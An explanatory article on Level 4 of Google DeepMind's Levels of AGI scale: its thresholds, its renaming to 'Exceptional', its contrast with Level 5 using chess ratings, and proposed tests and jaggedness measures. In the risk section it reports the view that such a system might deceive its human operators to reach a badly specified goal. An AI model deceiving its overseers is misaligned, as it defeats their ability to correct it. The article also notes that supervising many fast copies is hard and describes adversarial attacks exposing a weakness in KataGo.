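# Level 4 of Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: "Virtuoso AGI", now "Exceptional AGI"

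## What Level 4 requires and how it got its two names

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle most of the intellectual tasks people can. Researchers have never agreed on how well such a system must perform, or on how many tasks, to count as AGI. In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scale of levels instead of a single threshold. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023) analysed nine prominent definitions of AGI, drew six principles from them and built a scale that could classify both existing and future systems. Level 4, the second-highest level, describes a general system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks.

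### The scale

The scale has two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given performance level, and is either Narrow or General. A program that plays only chess, such as IBM's Deep Blue, can rate high on performance and still be Narrow. The thresholds below follow *Levels of AGI* (Morris, 2024), the lead author's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, with the newer name for Level 4 added.

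| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | no AI | no AI |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Emerging Narrow AI | Emerging AGI |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent Narrow AI | Competent AGI |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert Narrow AI | Expert AGI |
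| 4, Exceptional (Virtuoso until 2025) | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Exceptional Narrow AI | Exceptional AGI |
| 5, Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | Superhuman Narrow AI | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

A system is compared with an unskilled person at Level 1, with skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4, and with everybody at Level 5. About 50% of skilled adults do as well as a system that only just reaches Level 2. That share falls to about 10% at the bottom of Level 3 and about 1% at the bottom of Level 4.

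A system already counts as AGI, with a qualifier, at Level 1. Google DeepMind's everyday definition of AGI also sets a lower bar than Level 4. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", with no mention of the top hundredth.

### The rules that fix the threshold

Morris and colleagues calculate percentiles only among adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction makes a large difference for a skill like writing in Icelandic. Almost any fluent Icelander is in the top 1% of the world's adults at it, because nearly everyone else cannot write a sentence in the language. To reach the 99th percentile among adults who are literate and fluent in Icelandic, a person has to be a very good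 writer.

The system must meet this standard on most tasks. Morris and colleagues rate a system by the minimum performance it shows over most tasks, so better performance on a few does not raise its rating. For example, they rated the language models of September 2023, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2, as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. They therefore placed these models at Level 1 overall. By the same reasoning, a system that outperformed every living mathematician would fall short of Level 4 if it did most other cognitive work only as well as the median professional.

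Hardly any person could meet such a standard. If abilities were independent, the chance of being in the top 1% at five given tasks would be 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. The true odds are better because abilities tend to go together, but the calculation shows how demanding the word "most" makes the definition. Level 4 requires meeting the specialist's standard in nearly all areas at once.

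The scale covers cognitive tasks and does not require physical ones, so a system with no body can reach Level 4. The cognitive tasks include metacognitive ones, which involve managing one's own thinking and learning. The main example is learning new skills, and another is knowing when to ask a person for help. Morris and colleagues expect the ability to learn new skills to speed up progress to the next level, which is one reason it is particularly important.

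The rating also depends on what a system has shown it can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A laboratory could have a Level 4 system that it never releases. This rule lets testers measure a dangerous skill, such as deception or advanced biochemistry, inside a sealed environment.

Rating a system by its potential also creates a difficulty, which "Levels of AGI" illustrates with DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. The paper estimates that DALL-E 2 reached Level 3 at its one task because it produced better pictures than most people can draw, but not Level 4 because it made errors such as hands with the wrong number of fingers. It adds that the system might be only Level 2 in ordinary use, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. The paper concludes that benchmarks should measure performance as deployed. That is in tension with rating potential, and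 a tester would have to decide whether an expert or an ordinary user writes the prompts.

### What the authors left open

Morris and colleagues do not supply a test, because they think designing one is too complex for a single paper and needs views from other organisations and disciplines. They say a benchmark should cover language, mathematical and logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning new skills, and creativity, but they do not specify the tasks. Since nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do, they want a "living benchmark" with an agreed procedure for adding new tasks.

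"Levels of AGI" does not set an exact share of tasks, such as 90%, that a system must pass. According to a footnote, the share will be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, because individual people are generally intelligent without being consistent across all tasks. Under the looser standard in the main text, a system that passes "the majority" of the benchmark at a given performance level, including tasks the testers have added, has that level of generality for practical purposes. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, a bare majority is 501, while a very high percentage might be 950 or more. Two evaluators could therefore both follow the paper, test the same system and disagree about whether it had reached Level 4.

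Ruling a system out looks easier, since it takes only "several" tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. But several failures out of 1,000 would still leave a pass rate above 99%, so this test also has to be reconciled with the allowance for imperfection. A sensible reading is that the failures must be of a common, telling kind. The paper does say that at some point any undiscovered failures become too specialised or atypical to matter in practice.

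The definition of Level 4 leaves two more questions open. Morris and colleagues include metacognitive tasks among those a general system should do, but they list as an open question whether any of these tasks is required at a given level. If none is, a system could in principle fail the skill-learning tasks and still qualify by doing well on enough others. It is also unclear whether the people in the comparison should have tools, including AI tools. Morris and colleagues suggest that this depends on the task. They would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern driver-assistance features, because that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, a system doing office work would be compared with the top 1% of professionals using AI tools, and the standard would rise whenever those tools improved.

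Level 4's definition contains an exact number, but the rest of it is imprecise. There was no concrete testing protocol until 2026.

### What the paper attaches to Level 4

Morris and colleagues analysed nine definitions of AGI and matched Level 4 to the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The match is reasonable but imperfect, because much economically valuable work is physical and Level 4 leaves physical tasks out. The charter also does not specify which humans the systems must outperform. It could mean the average worker or, on a strict reading, every worker, and Level 4 lies between the two. OpenAI has since put less weight on the wording, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission of making AGI benefit humanity without repeating the definition.

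The charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, whereas Morris and colleagues rate it on a separate scale that describes how people and an AI system share the work. That scale also runs from 0 to 5, so the two are easy to confuse. The AI is a tool at Autonomy Level 1, a consultant at 2, a collaborator at 3, an expert that leads while a person guides it at 4, and a fully autonomous agent at 5.

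"Levels of AGI" pairs each autonomy level with the capability that makes it possible or likely, and lists Level 4 and ASI as the likely points for Autonomy Level 5. Its example is an autonomous personal assistant, which it described in 2023 as not yet available. The paper defines a fully autonomous system as one that acts as its users intend without constant oversight and consults them when it should. The pairing predicts how much autonomy becomes workable, not how much people must use. The owner of a Level 4 system could still use it only as a consultant, and according to the paper, safety will sometimes call for that.

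"Levels of AGI" lists two example risks for Autonomy Level 5, which are misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and concentration of power. The paper also links risks to performance levels. Below Level 3, it predicts that harm will come mostly from what people do with AI. At Level 3, it predicts economic disruption as AI becomes able to replace human labour in more and more industries. It describes many concerns about existential risk as most likely to emerge at Level 4 and ASI, because a system able to outperform its human operators across a broad range of tasks might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal.

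These are informed guesses. The paper offers no data for them and calls for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level. It also says that the order in which a system acquires its skills may matter, which weakens the link between risk and level. For example, a system that became strong in chemical engineering before it became strong in ethical reasoning could be dangerous. Such a system might still be at Level 2 overall, because its strength in one field would not raise a rating set by its weaker skills.

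### From "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional"

Morris and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 4 November 2023 and have revised it four times. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the conference version, appeared in July 2024 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. It was published as a position paper, and the formatting rules for that category required a small change to the title. Level 4 was named "Virtuoso" in all of these versions.

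Level 4 was renamed "Exceptional AGI" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, published in April 2025. In a footnote, Shah, Irpan and colleagues acknowledge the original term and say they believe the new one "better captures this capability level". They do not say what was wrong with the old one. Perhaps "virtuoso" suggested brilliance on a single instrument, which is a poor image for a system defined by its breadth. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers, so the change did not come from outsiders.

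Morris and colleagues then adopted the name in their revision of 24 September 2025 and explained the change in a footnote. The threshold stayed at the 99th percentile, so "Virtuoso AGI" in a 2024 text and "Exceptional AGI" in a 2026 text refer to the same level.

### Why the 2025 safety plan uses Level 4

Shah and colleagues write that different harms depend on different capabilities, so nobody can name one level at which the risks they discuss will appear. They chose Level 4 "for illustrative purposes", to give readers a concrete system to imagine, and they can already identify several types of severe risk at that level. Their definition covers "a wide range of non-physical tasks", which is slightly looser than the original definition by Morris and colleagues, which covers most cognitive tasks.

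A problem that Shah and colleagues call the evidence dilemma helps explain this choice. Developers of most technologies can release a product in stages and fix problems as they appear. But the plan covers only harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, and waiting for those to appear is unacceptable. Early precautions, however, rest on thin evidence and may prove useless or counterproductive. As a compromise, Shah and colleagues work now on risks whose underlying capabilities they can foresee and defer the rest until more is known. They defer novel risks from superintelligence because such a system would probably have capabilities that no one has yet thought of, which are hard to design protections against.

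The plan covers conversational systems, agents, AI that does the kind of AI research people do, and even systems whose concepts unaided humans struggle to follow, provided they are only moderately ahead of their overseers. It excludes systems that edit their own internal parameters. It also excludes "goal drift", the possibility that a system learns so much while in use that its aims change. But learning new skills is part of what a general system should do on the Levels of AGI scale, so a system that fully met this part of Level 4 might create a risk that the plan excludes. Shah and colleagues judged in early 2025 that AI learning of this kind was still much too weak to cause goal drift, and said that developers should keep watching it.

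Deferring work on some risks is safe only if those risks give some warning. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" therefore assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not leap ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be fast in calendar time. The paper considers it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and that AI systems will then speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further. It also sees no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at the level of the most capable people. Under these assumptions, the period between Level 4 and something well beyond it could be short, even if development passes through every stage in between. The paper accepts this and concludes that AI will have to take on a growing part of the safety research too.

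Fourteen months later, Google DeepMind researchers returned to part of the postponed subject in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). They examine four routes from human-level AGI to superintelligence: further scaling, a paradigm shift, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. They do not rule out that progress will keep accelerating over the next few years. If it does, they argue, it could be a mistake to picture the arrival of human-level AGI as a single transformative step.

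## How Level 4 differs from Level 5, "Superhuman"

At a given task, about one in a hundred skilled adults may still be better than a Level 4 system, but nobody is better than a Level 5 system. The two thresholds are one percentage point apart, but the best people can be far better than those who only just make the top 1%. Chess is a good place to measure this gap because every serious tournament player has an official rating.

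### The gap in chess

FIDE, the International Chess Federation, uses the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated d points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, so a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76.

Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed FIDE's list for August 2025, which contained 201,015 players with a median rating of 1715. The top 1% was therefore about 2,010 people. The analysis does not give the rating of the 2,010th player, but its figures for titled players allow an estimate. Half of the 2,433 International Masters had at least 2342 points, and about three quarters of the 1,306 grandmasters had at least 2409. Together, these are roughly 2,200 people, more than the top 1%, so the 99th percentile cannot be below 2342. A reasonable estimate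 is between 2350 and 2400.

The world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, was rated 2732 in June 2026, which ranked him 18th in the world (chessstats.app, *Top Standard Chess Players*). In late November he was defending his title against Javokhir Sindarov (ChessBase, *World Championship Game 5*, 2026). The highest-rated player is Magnus Carlsen, who was rated 2804 in December 2026 (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026).

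| Point on the scale | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median rated player, August 2025 | 1715 |
| 99th percentile, August 2025 | about 2350 to 2400 (estimate) |
| World champion (Gukesh), June 2026 | 2732 |
| Highest-rated player (Carlsen), December 2026 | 2804 |
| Highest human rating ever (Carlsen, 2014) | 2882 |

By the Elo formula, the champion would score between 87% and 90% against a player at the 99th percentile, and Carlsen would score between 91% and 93%. A program that barely reached Level 4 would be better than 99% of tournament players but would score only 10% to 13% against the champion. A program slightly weaker than Carlsen would also be at Level 4, although it would beat the first program about as heavily as Carlsen would.

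Level 5 requires outperforming 100% of humans, so its boundary depends on how well the best person is performing at the time. In chess, Magnus Carlsen had a rating of 2841 in June 2026 and lost almost 20 points at a single event in Budapest later that year. A program that played steadily at 2820 would have been at Level 4 in June and at Level 5 in December. Measured against Carlsen's 2014 peak, it would be at Level 4 on both dates. The definition does not specify whether "100% of humans" means everyone alive or everyone who has ever lived.

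The Level 4 boundary depends heavily on the reference population, though one player's bad month wouldn't shift it. *Chess Statistics Today* (Friedel, 2025) counts 502,209 people on FIDE's standard list, probably including people who no longer play, which makes the top 1% about 5,000 people instead of 2,000. A quarter of the players on the August 2025 list were born in 2009 or later, so they were not adults. The list also leaves out most casual players, who have no FIDE rating. Adding them would lower the 99th percentile, perhaps by hundreds of points, but the Level 5 boundary would stay the same because Carlsen would still be the best player.

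### Where the narrow examples belong

Morris and colleagues illustrate the two levels with narrow systems. Their Level 4 examples are Deep Blue and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Their Level 5 examples are AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself; Stockfish, a free chess program; and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence.

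Deep Blue lost its first match against Garry Kasparov, then world champion, 4–2 in February 1996. An upgraded version won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016. A newer version beat Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0 in May 2017.

On these results, only the 1996 version of Deep Blue is clearly Level 4. It scored two points out of six against Kasparov, which implies a rating about 120 points below his. That is far above the 99th percentile but short of first place. The 1997 version and AlphaGo both beat the best human players available, so there is a good case for placing them at Level 5 under the wording of the thresholds.

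The systems listed at Level 5 have much larger margins. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any person, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Shah and colleagues compare the top chess program's 2024 rating of 3643 with Carlsen's peak of 2882 and calculate an expected win rate of 98.8% for the program. This figure is approximate because chess programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other, so their scale may not exactly match FIDE's. In a blind protein structure prediction contest in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, while the next-best team's was nearly three times as large. The other teams were research groups that also used their own software, so the contest did not compare AlphaFold with unaided people.

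Morris and colleagues do not explain why they put AlphaGo and Deep Blue a level below the others. They describe the placements as approximations, based on the literature and on experience with deployed systems. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, describe Deep Blue as an early example of superhuman performance and write that AI has convincingly shown such performance in Go. They also cite Watson, the IBM system that beat two of the strongest players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Morris and colleagues list Watson at Level 2, though they may have had IBM's later commercial products in mind.

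The split has several possible explanations, none of which the paper confirms. Morris and colleagues may have reserved Level 5 for systems with an overwhelming margin. Deep Blue and AlphaGo each lost at least one game to a person, whereas nobody expects a grandmaster to beat today's Stockfish on equal terms. This fits most of the match results, but their references for AlphaGo include a 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a version that beat the program from the Lee Sedol match 100–0. They may instead have thought the evidence too thin for Level 5. Deep Blue won its six-game match against Kasparov by one point, so reversing one of its wins would have made Kasparov the winner. Or they may not have weighed the placements very carefully, since the examples are there to help readers picture the levels.

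The placements technically fit the definition, because a system that beats everybody also meets the threshold of "at least the 99th percentile". But anyone who learns what Level 4 means from these examples will picture a much stronger system than the definition requires.

Self-driving cars are a borderline case. In the January 2024 version of the paper, Morris and colleagues write that a fully autonomous car would probably be a Level 5 narrow system. They concede in a footnote that Level 4 is arguable, but suspect that cars will have to be superhuman before the public accepts them as safe. The 2025 version has "Level 4 or 5" instead. The footnote mixes how well a car drives with how well it must drive for people to trust it, and only the first bears on its rating.

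Even the first question is hard to answer at Level 5. Many people drive for decades without a serious crash, and no car can improve on that record. Researchers can compare a fleet's crash rate with the average for a group of drivers, but individual drivers crash too rarely for anyone to rank them reliably, let alone identify the best.

### Winning on average and winning always

"Outperforms" could mean that a system does better than each person on average or that it does better every time. Under the second meaning, the best chess programs might not qualify, because even the 98.8% score that Shah and colleagues calculate leaves the human player a little more than one point in a hundred games.

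Go is a harder case. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any professional under normal conditions. In work published from 2022, researchers trained a second program to look for KataGo's weaknesses and found that KataGo misjudged certain large, encircled groups of stones. Human amateurs learned to exploit this weakness and beat top Go programs without a computer's help during the game. The second program was generally weak enough for amateurs to beat.

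KataGo is still at Level 5 on the average reading, since it would win almost every game against opponents who play normally, but not on the strict reading, since some people with modest skill can beat it repeatedly. The average reading fits the rest of the scale better, because a percentile compares overall scores, and a person at the 99th percentile also has bad days. It is also the only reading that a system that sometimes makes mistakes could satisfy.

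KataGo's average performance does not show that the amateurs could make it fail whenever they liked, which they could not have done if its failures were random. In a general system that handled money or computer security, such a weakness might matter more than average performance. This also applies at Level 4, so testers would do well to report both a system's percentile and its performance against people who are trying to make it fail.

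### Tasks that no person can do

The difference between the levels is not only one of skill. Morris and colleagues argue that a Level 5 system may also handle a wider range of tasks, including some that people fundamentally cannot do. Their reasoning is that a system with an ability no human has outperforms all humans at it by definition. They give three examples of what an artificial superintelligence might do:

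- decode people's thoughts by analysing brain signals
- make high-quality predictions by analysing large volumes of data
- communicate with animals by finding patterns in their calls, brain waves or body language

Level 5 requires none of these. A general system that did every human task better than any human, but could do nothing else, would still qualify.

Level 4 is defined by a percentile of skilled adults, so it can't be measured on tasks that no adult can do. Because nobody can read thoughts from raw brain signals, for example, a tester could not count that task for or against a system's Level 4 rating.

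A narrow system can reach Level 5 without being good at its task, because the level only compares it with people. If no person can do a task at all, any success at it outperforms 100% of humans. Suppose a device used only brain signals to guess which of ten words a person was thinking of, and was right 30% of the time. It would be a superhuman narrow system even though most of its guesses were wrong.

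Prediction fits less well with the other two examples because people already forecast elections, prices and the weather, and researchers can score and rank their forecasts. A system with what Morris and colleagues call "oracular abilities" would be doing a human task extremely well, and a tester could place it at Level 4 or Level 5 by comparing its scores with people's.

### Why "100% of humans" is hard to test

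Nobody can test every human, so a claim about all humans must rely on a sample or on a search for the best people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a large sample of adults on ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning. In its strongest example, a system scores at the 99th percentile on all ten. A footnote describes a somewhat stronger test, in which the system would have to equal or beat the highest score in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

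This is because a maximum depends on one person. In a random sample of 1,000, about ten people will be above the population's 99th percentile. The number will usually be between about 4 and 16, so the sample's 99th percentile will usually fall between the population's 98.4th and 99.6th percentiles, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

The top score is less informative, because on average 1/(n + 1) of the population is better than the best of n randomly chosen people. For a sample of 1,000, that is about 0.1%, or about a million people in a population of one billion. The sample also contains no information about how much better those people are.

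In chess, for example, a tester who drew 1,000 names at random from FIDE's August 2025 list would have about a one in 200 chance of drawing Carlsen. On average, the best player in the sample would rank about 200th in the world. In 2025 Hou Yifan, ranked 102nd, was rated 2633 according to Friedel, about 200 points below Carlsen. A program could therefore beat everyone in the sample and still lose badly to the world's best.

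Burnell and colleagues blur the two standards when they illustrate the profile of a hypothetical top system. They describe it in the main text as scoring at the 99th percentile, but in the caption as outperforming the sample maximum. The difference would be negligible in a sample of 100 people, but in a sample of 1,000, about ten people would score above the 99th percentile. The researchers also warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and that even a system with this profile would need further scrutiny.

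A tester could instead compare the system directly with the best people. That works for chess and Go because decades of competition have identified them, but most cognitive work has no world ranking. Nobody knows who is best at explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient or spotting a flaw in a contract, so a tester can't make the comparison. A general system would need to outperform the best people on most tasks, so a Level 5 rating would have to rest partly on inference. Level 4 is easier to test because it requires only a good sample of skilled people, although finding one for each of many skills would still be expensive.

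### Many copies of a Level 4 system

Both levels compare a single system with a single person, but many copies of a system can run at once. Shah and colleagues point out that merely automating current human abilities and running them at much larger scales and speeds could produce results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish. A developer who ran 10,000 copies of a Level 4 system, each working ten times as fast as a person, would have the labour of 100,000 people in the top 1% of their fields, even if no copy were better than the best human at anything.

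How much running many copies of a system adds depends on the task. Some work divides easily, such as checking every line of code in a country's power grid or reading everything ever published on a disease. No individual could finish either job in a lifetime, but a large number of copies might do it in days. Other work depends on the quality of a single line of thought. In 1999 Kasparov played an internet game against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. He won, although the team played far better than most of its members could have alone. Copies of one system also tend to share the same blind spots, so another copy's opinion is worth less than an independent expert's.

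The argument also makes it less clear what a tester should rate. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating a whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, and note that modern systems may be able to call on other AI systems. Under that approach, a model rated Level 4 on its own could be part of a larger system rated Level 5.

Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap between an AI system and its overseer widens, especially at machine scale and speed. A specialist in the top 1% might be able to check the work of one Level 4 system in their own field but could not keep up with 10,000 copies. This is one reason Shah and colleagues plan to use AI in oversight.

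## The case for ranking AI against people, and how a Level 4 test would work

Every level above 0 compares AI with people, a choice Google DeepMind's researchers defend mostly for practical reasons. People are the only known example of broad ability. Testing whether a machine is general requires a list of what a general intelligence can do, and psychologists and neuroscientists have spent decades compiling one for humans. Burnell and colleagues, whose March 2026 proposal is the nearest thing to a Level 4 test, take their list from that research. They do not treat it as complete, since AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with laser pulses.

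Percentiles are also easy to understand. To compare 13 out of 15 on a mathematics paper with 41% on a set of visual puzzles, a reader has to know how people do on each. Percentiles put both scores on one scale, so a minister or a manager can compare them without knowing anything about the tests.

The most important argument for ranking AI against people is that it helps predict AI's effects. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that many worries about AI are about the gap between what it can do and what people can do. They would judge how dangerous an AI is as a hacker, for example, by comparing it with expert programmers. For jobs, they hypothesise that a system with very uneven abilities will mostly complement workers, who keep an advantage wherever it is weak. A system without weak spots might have little effect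 until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly and wholesale. The paper has no labour-market data for this, and employers will care about price and reliability as well as rank. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could predict either effect from a scale that didn't compare AI with people.

### The protocol of Burnell and colleagues

The proposal divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and suppressing an impulsive response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. The 2023 paper called for a benchmark that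 included creativity, but Burnell and colleagues don't make it a separate faculty because they doubt that testers could isolate it and grade it objectively.

In the first stage, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should target one ability, so that testers can tell what caused a failure. The questions should be private, because a system trained on them may be recalling the answers. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy for people to the limit of human ability, since AI sometimes fails the easy ones. They should also use a mix of formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores.

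A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues rate whole systems, so if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. They think designers will have to resolve this problem separately for each test. The people should be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, a different reference population from the "skilled adults" of the 2023 scale.

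In the last stage, testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness, and one above the median on all ten should do well in many real situations. The strongest of the proposed patterns, the 99th percentile on all ten, is the closest equivalent to Level 4.

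To get a single percentile for a faculty at this stage, testers must combine scores from many tasks, and the simplest method is to average them. But averaging fits poorly with the Levels of AGI scale, because it can hide weak spots that a rating by minimum performance would expose. A system could be brilliant at formal logic but mediocre at everyday cause and effect, and still rank near the top on reasoning.

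A high cognitive profile would not guarantee good work either. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers have not yet established how each faculty relates to performance in real jobs, and want developers to keep testing systems on the tasks those systems will actually do. They would also separately measure speed and propensities, such as a system's willingness to take risks.

### How many people a test would need

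The 99th percentile is hard to locate because so few people are near it. A random sample of 1,000 adults would contain, on average, 10 people above the population's true 99th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 3. A sample of 100 would contain one on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. Testers would need about 10,000 people to get the count right to within about 10%.

The range given earlier for a sample of 1,000, from the 98.4th to the 99.6th percentile, covers a meaningful difference in scores because scores spread out at the top. If they follow a normal curve, the two ends of the range are half a standard deviation apart, as far as the median is from the 69th percentile.

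Requiring the 99th percentile on all ten faculties compounds the problem. A system exactly at the threshold would have about an even chance of clearing each pass mark. If the errors in the ten pass marks were independent, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of clearing them all. The real chance would be higher, because the same people would take all the tests and the errors would be partly correlated. But a system would still have to be well above the threshold to pass reliably.

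Human baselines often come from very few people. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human score of 83.7%, based on nine participants. The claim on its website that people outperform every model is now crossed out. Nine people give a rough idea of typical performance, but there is only about a 9% chance that at least one of them is in the top 1%.

### What the proposal has produced so far

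Burnell and colleagues illustrated their profiles with hypothetical systems, and nobody seems to have published a full profile of a real one since, partly because there are too few tests. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues chose these five because existing tests covered them worst. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), one entrant's account, the organisers complained that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so a good score could come from either.

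There is little reporting on the outcome. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece, reports that the results came out on 1 June and that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on a technology forum, which may or may not be fair, that an AI had written another winning entry. The contest asked entrants to try their tests on leading AI models. A percentile also requires scores from a large sample of people, which are probably more expensive to collect.

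Several of the same researchers have since written a narrower test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions in families of four close variants, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and could solve every family when given four attempts. When a model had to get all the variants right on repeated attempts, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

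These models evidently have the abilities in question but do not use them consistently. A tester would find this clear weakness only by rating each model's dependable performance rather than its best. The exam exaggerates how often AI fails at simple things, though, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. They have kept most of the exam private. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 432 questions are unpublished. A second Kaggle contest, open until 15 December, is collecting more everyday questions that defeat current models.

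### The floor sets the level

Morris and colleagues call this kind of unevenness "jaggedness" in their January 2026 paper. People are uneven too, so they count a system as jagged only where its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. They keep the rule that a system's level is its capability floor, the standard it reaches across most tasks, and propose reporting the peaks separately.

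To draw the profile, testers convert each score into a z-score, the distance from the human average in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the system's score on a task, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. The paper cuts any z-score above a limit C to C and raises any below −C to −C. Without this clipping, a single enormous score could outweigh the rest, and a task that no person can do could produce an infinite score. The paper uses C = 3, which it describes as somewhat arbitrary. It suggests tying the limit to a human percentile instead, such as the 99th (z = 2.3) or the 99.9th (z = 3.1). A limit at the 99th percentile would make Level 4 and Level 5 scores identical.

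The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all N tasks:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ(z − z̄)² )

In this formula, z̄ is the average z-score. An index of 0 means the system is equally far above or below people at everything, so a uniformly poor system and a uniformly excellent one both score 0. The maximum is C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

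| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score (human average 6.24, standard deviation 3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025 z-score | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score (human average 64.2%, standard deviation 22.8 points) | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The index fell because the newer model improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics, where it was already strong. Both models are now old, and the paper uses the figures only to illustrate the method. The two human groups also differ, because the mathematics baseline comes from people good enough to enter a selective contest.

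The same scores illustrate the floor rule. On a normal curve, Gemini 3 Pro is at about the 98.9th percentile in mathematics, just below the Level 4 threshold, but at about the 68th on the puzzles. If cognition consisted only of these two tasks, its puzzle score would put it at Level 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about the 15th percentile on the puzzles, would be at Level 1 despite being near the 98th in mathematics.

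The index can also help rule out Level 4. With C = 3, a system at or above the 99th percentile on every task would have z-scores between 2.33 and 3, so its index could not exceed about 0.34. A low index does not establish Level 4, for the reason given above.

A system's level depends heavily on the list of tasks, so two testers could apply the same rule to the same system and report different levels. Morris and colleagues consider lists of mental faculties, of practical skills and of the jobs people give to AI. A list of mental faculties has ten or twenty entries, while one European catalogue of professional skills has about 14,000. Splitting a broad category into narrower ones tends to lower the system's lowest score, because weaknesses that were hidden in an average are then scored separately.

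Morris and colleagues see a high floor as a warning sign in itself. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a system with one brilliant skill and many poor ones is less likely to manage it alone. But they also accept that a system with a Level 2 floor and peaks in the right skills might bring changes that the 2023 scale led people to expect only at higher levels. Testers would miss that possibility if they published the level without the peaks.

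### Where AI stood in late 2026

At its best, AI now does what the best specialists have tried and failed to do, which is more than Level 4 requires. In November 2026, it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. Kelly and colleagues also cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous mathematical problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced two new results on the gaps between prime numbers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

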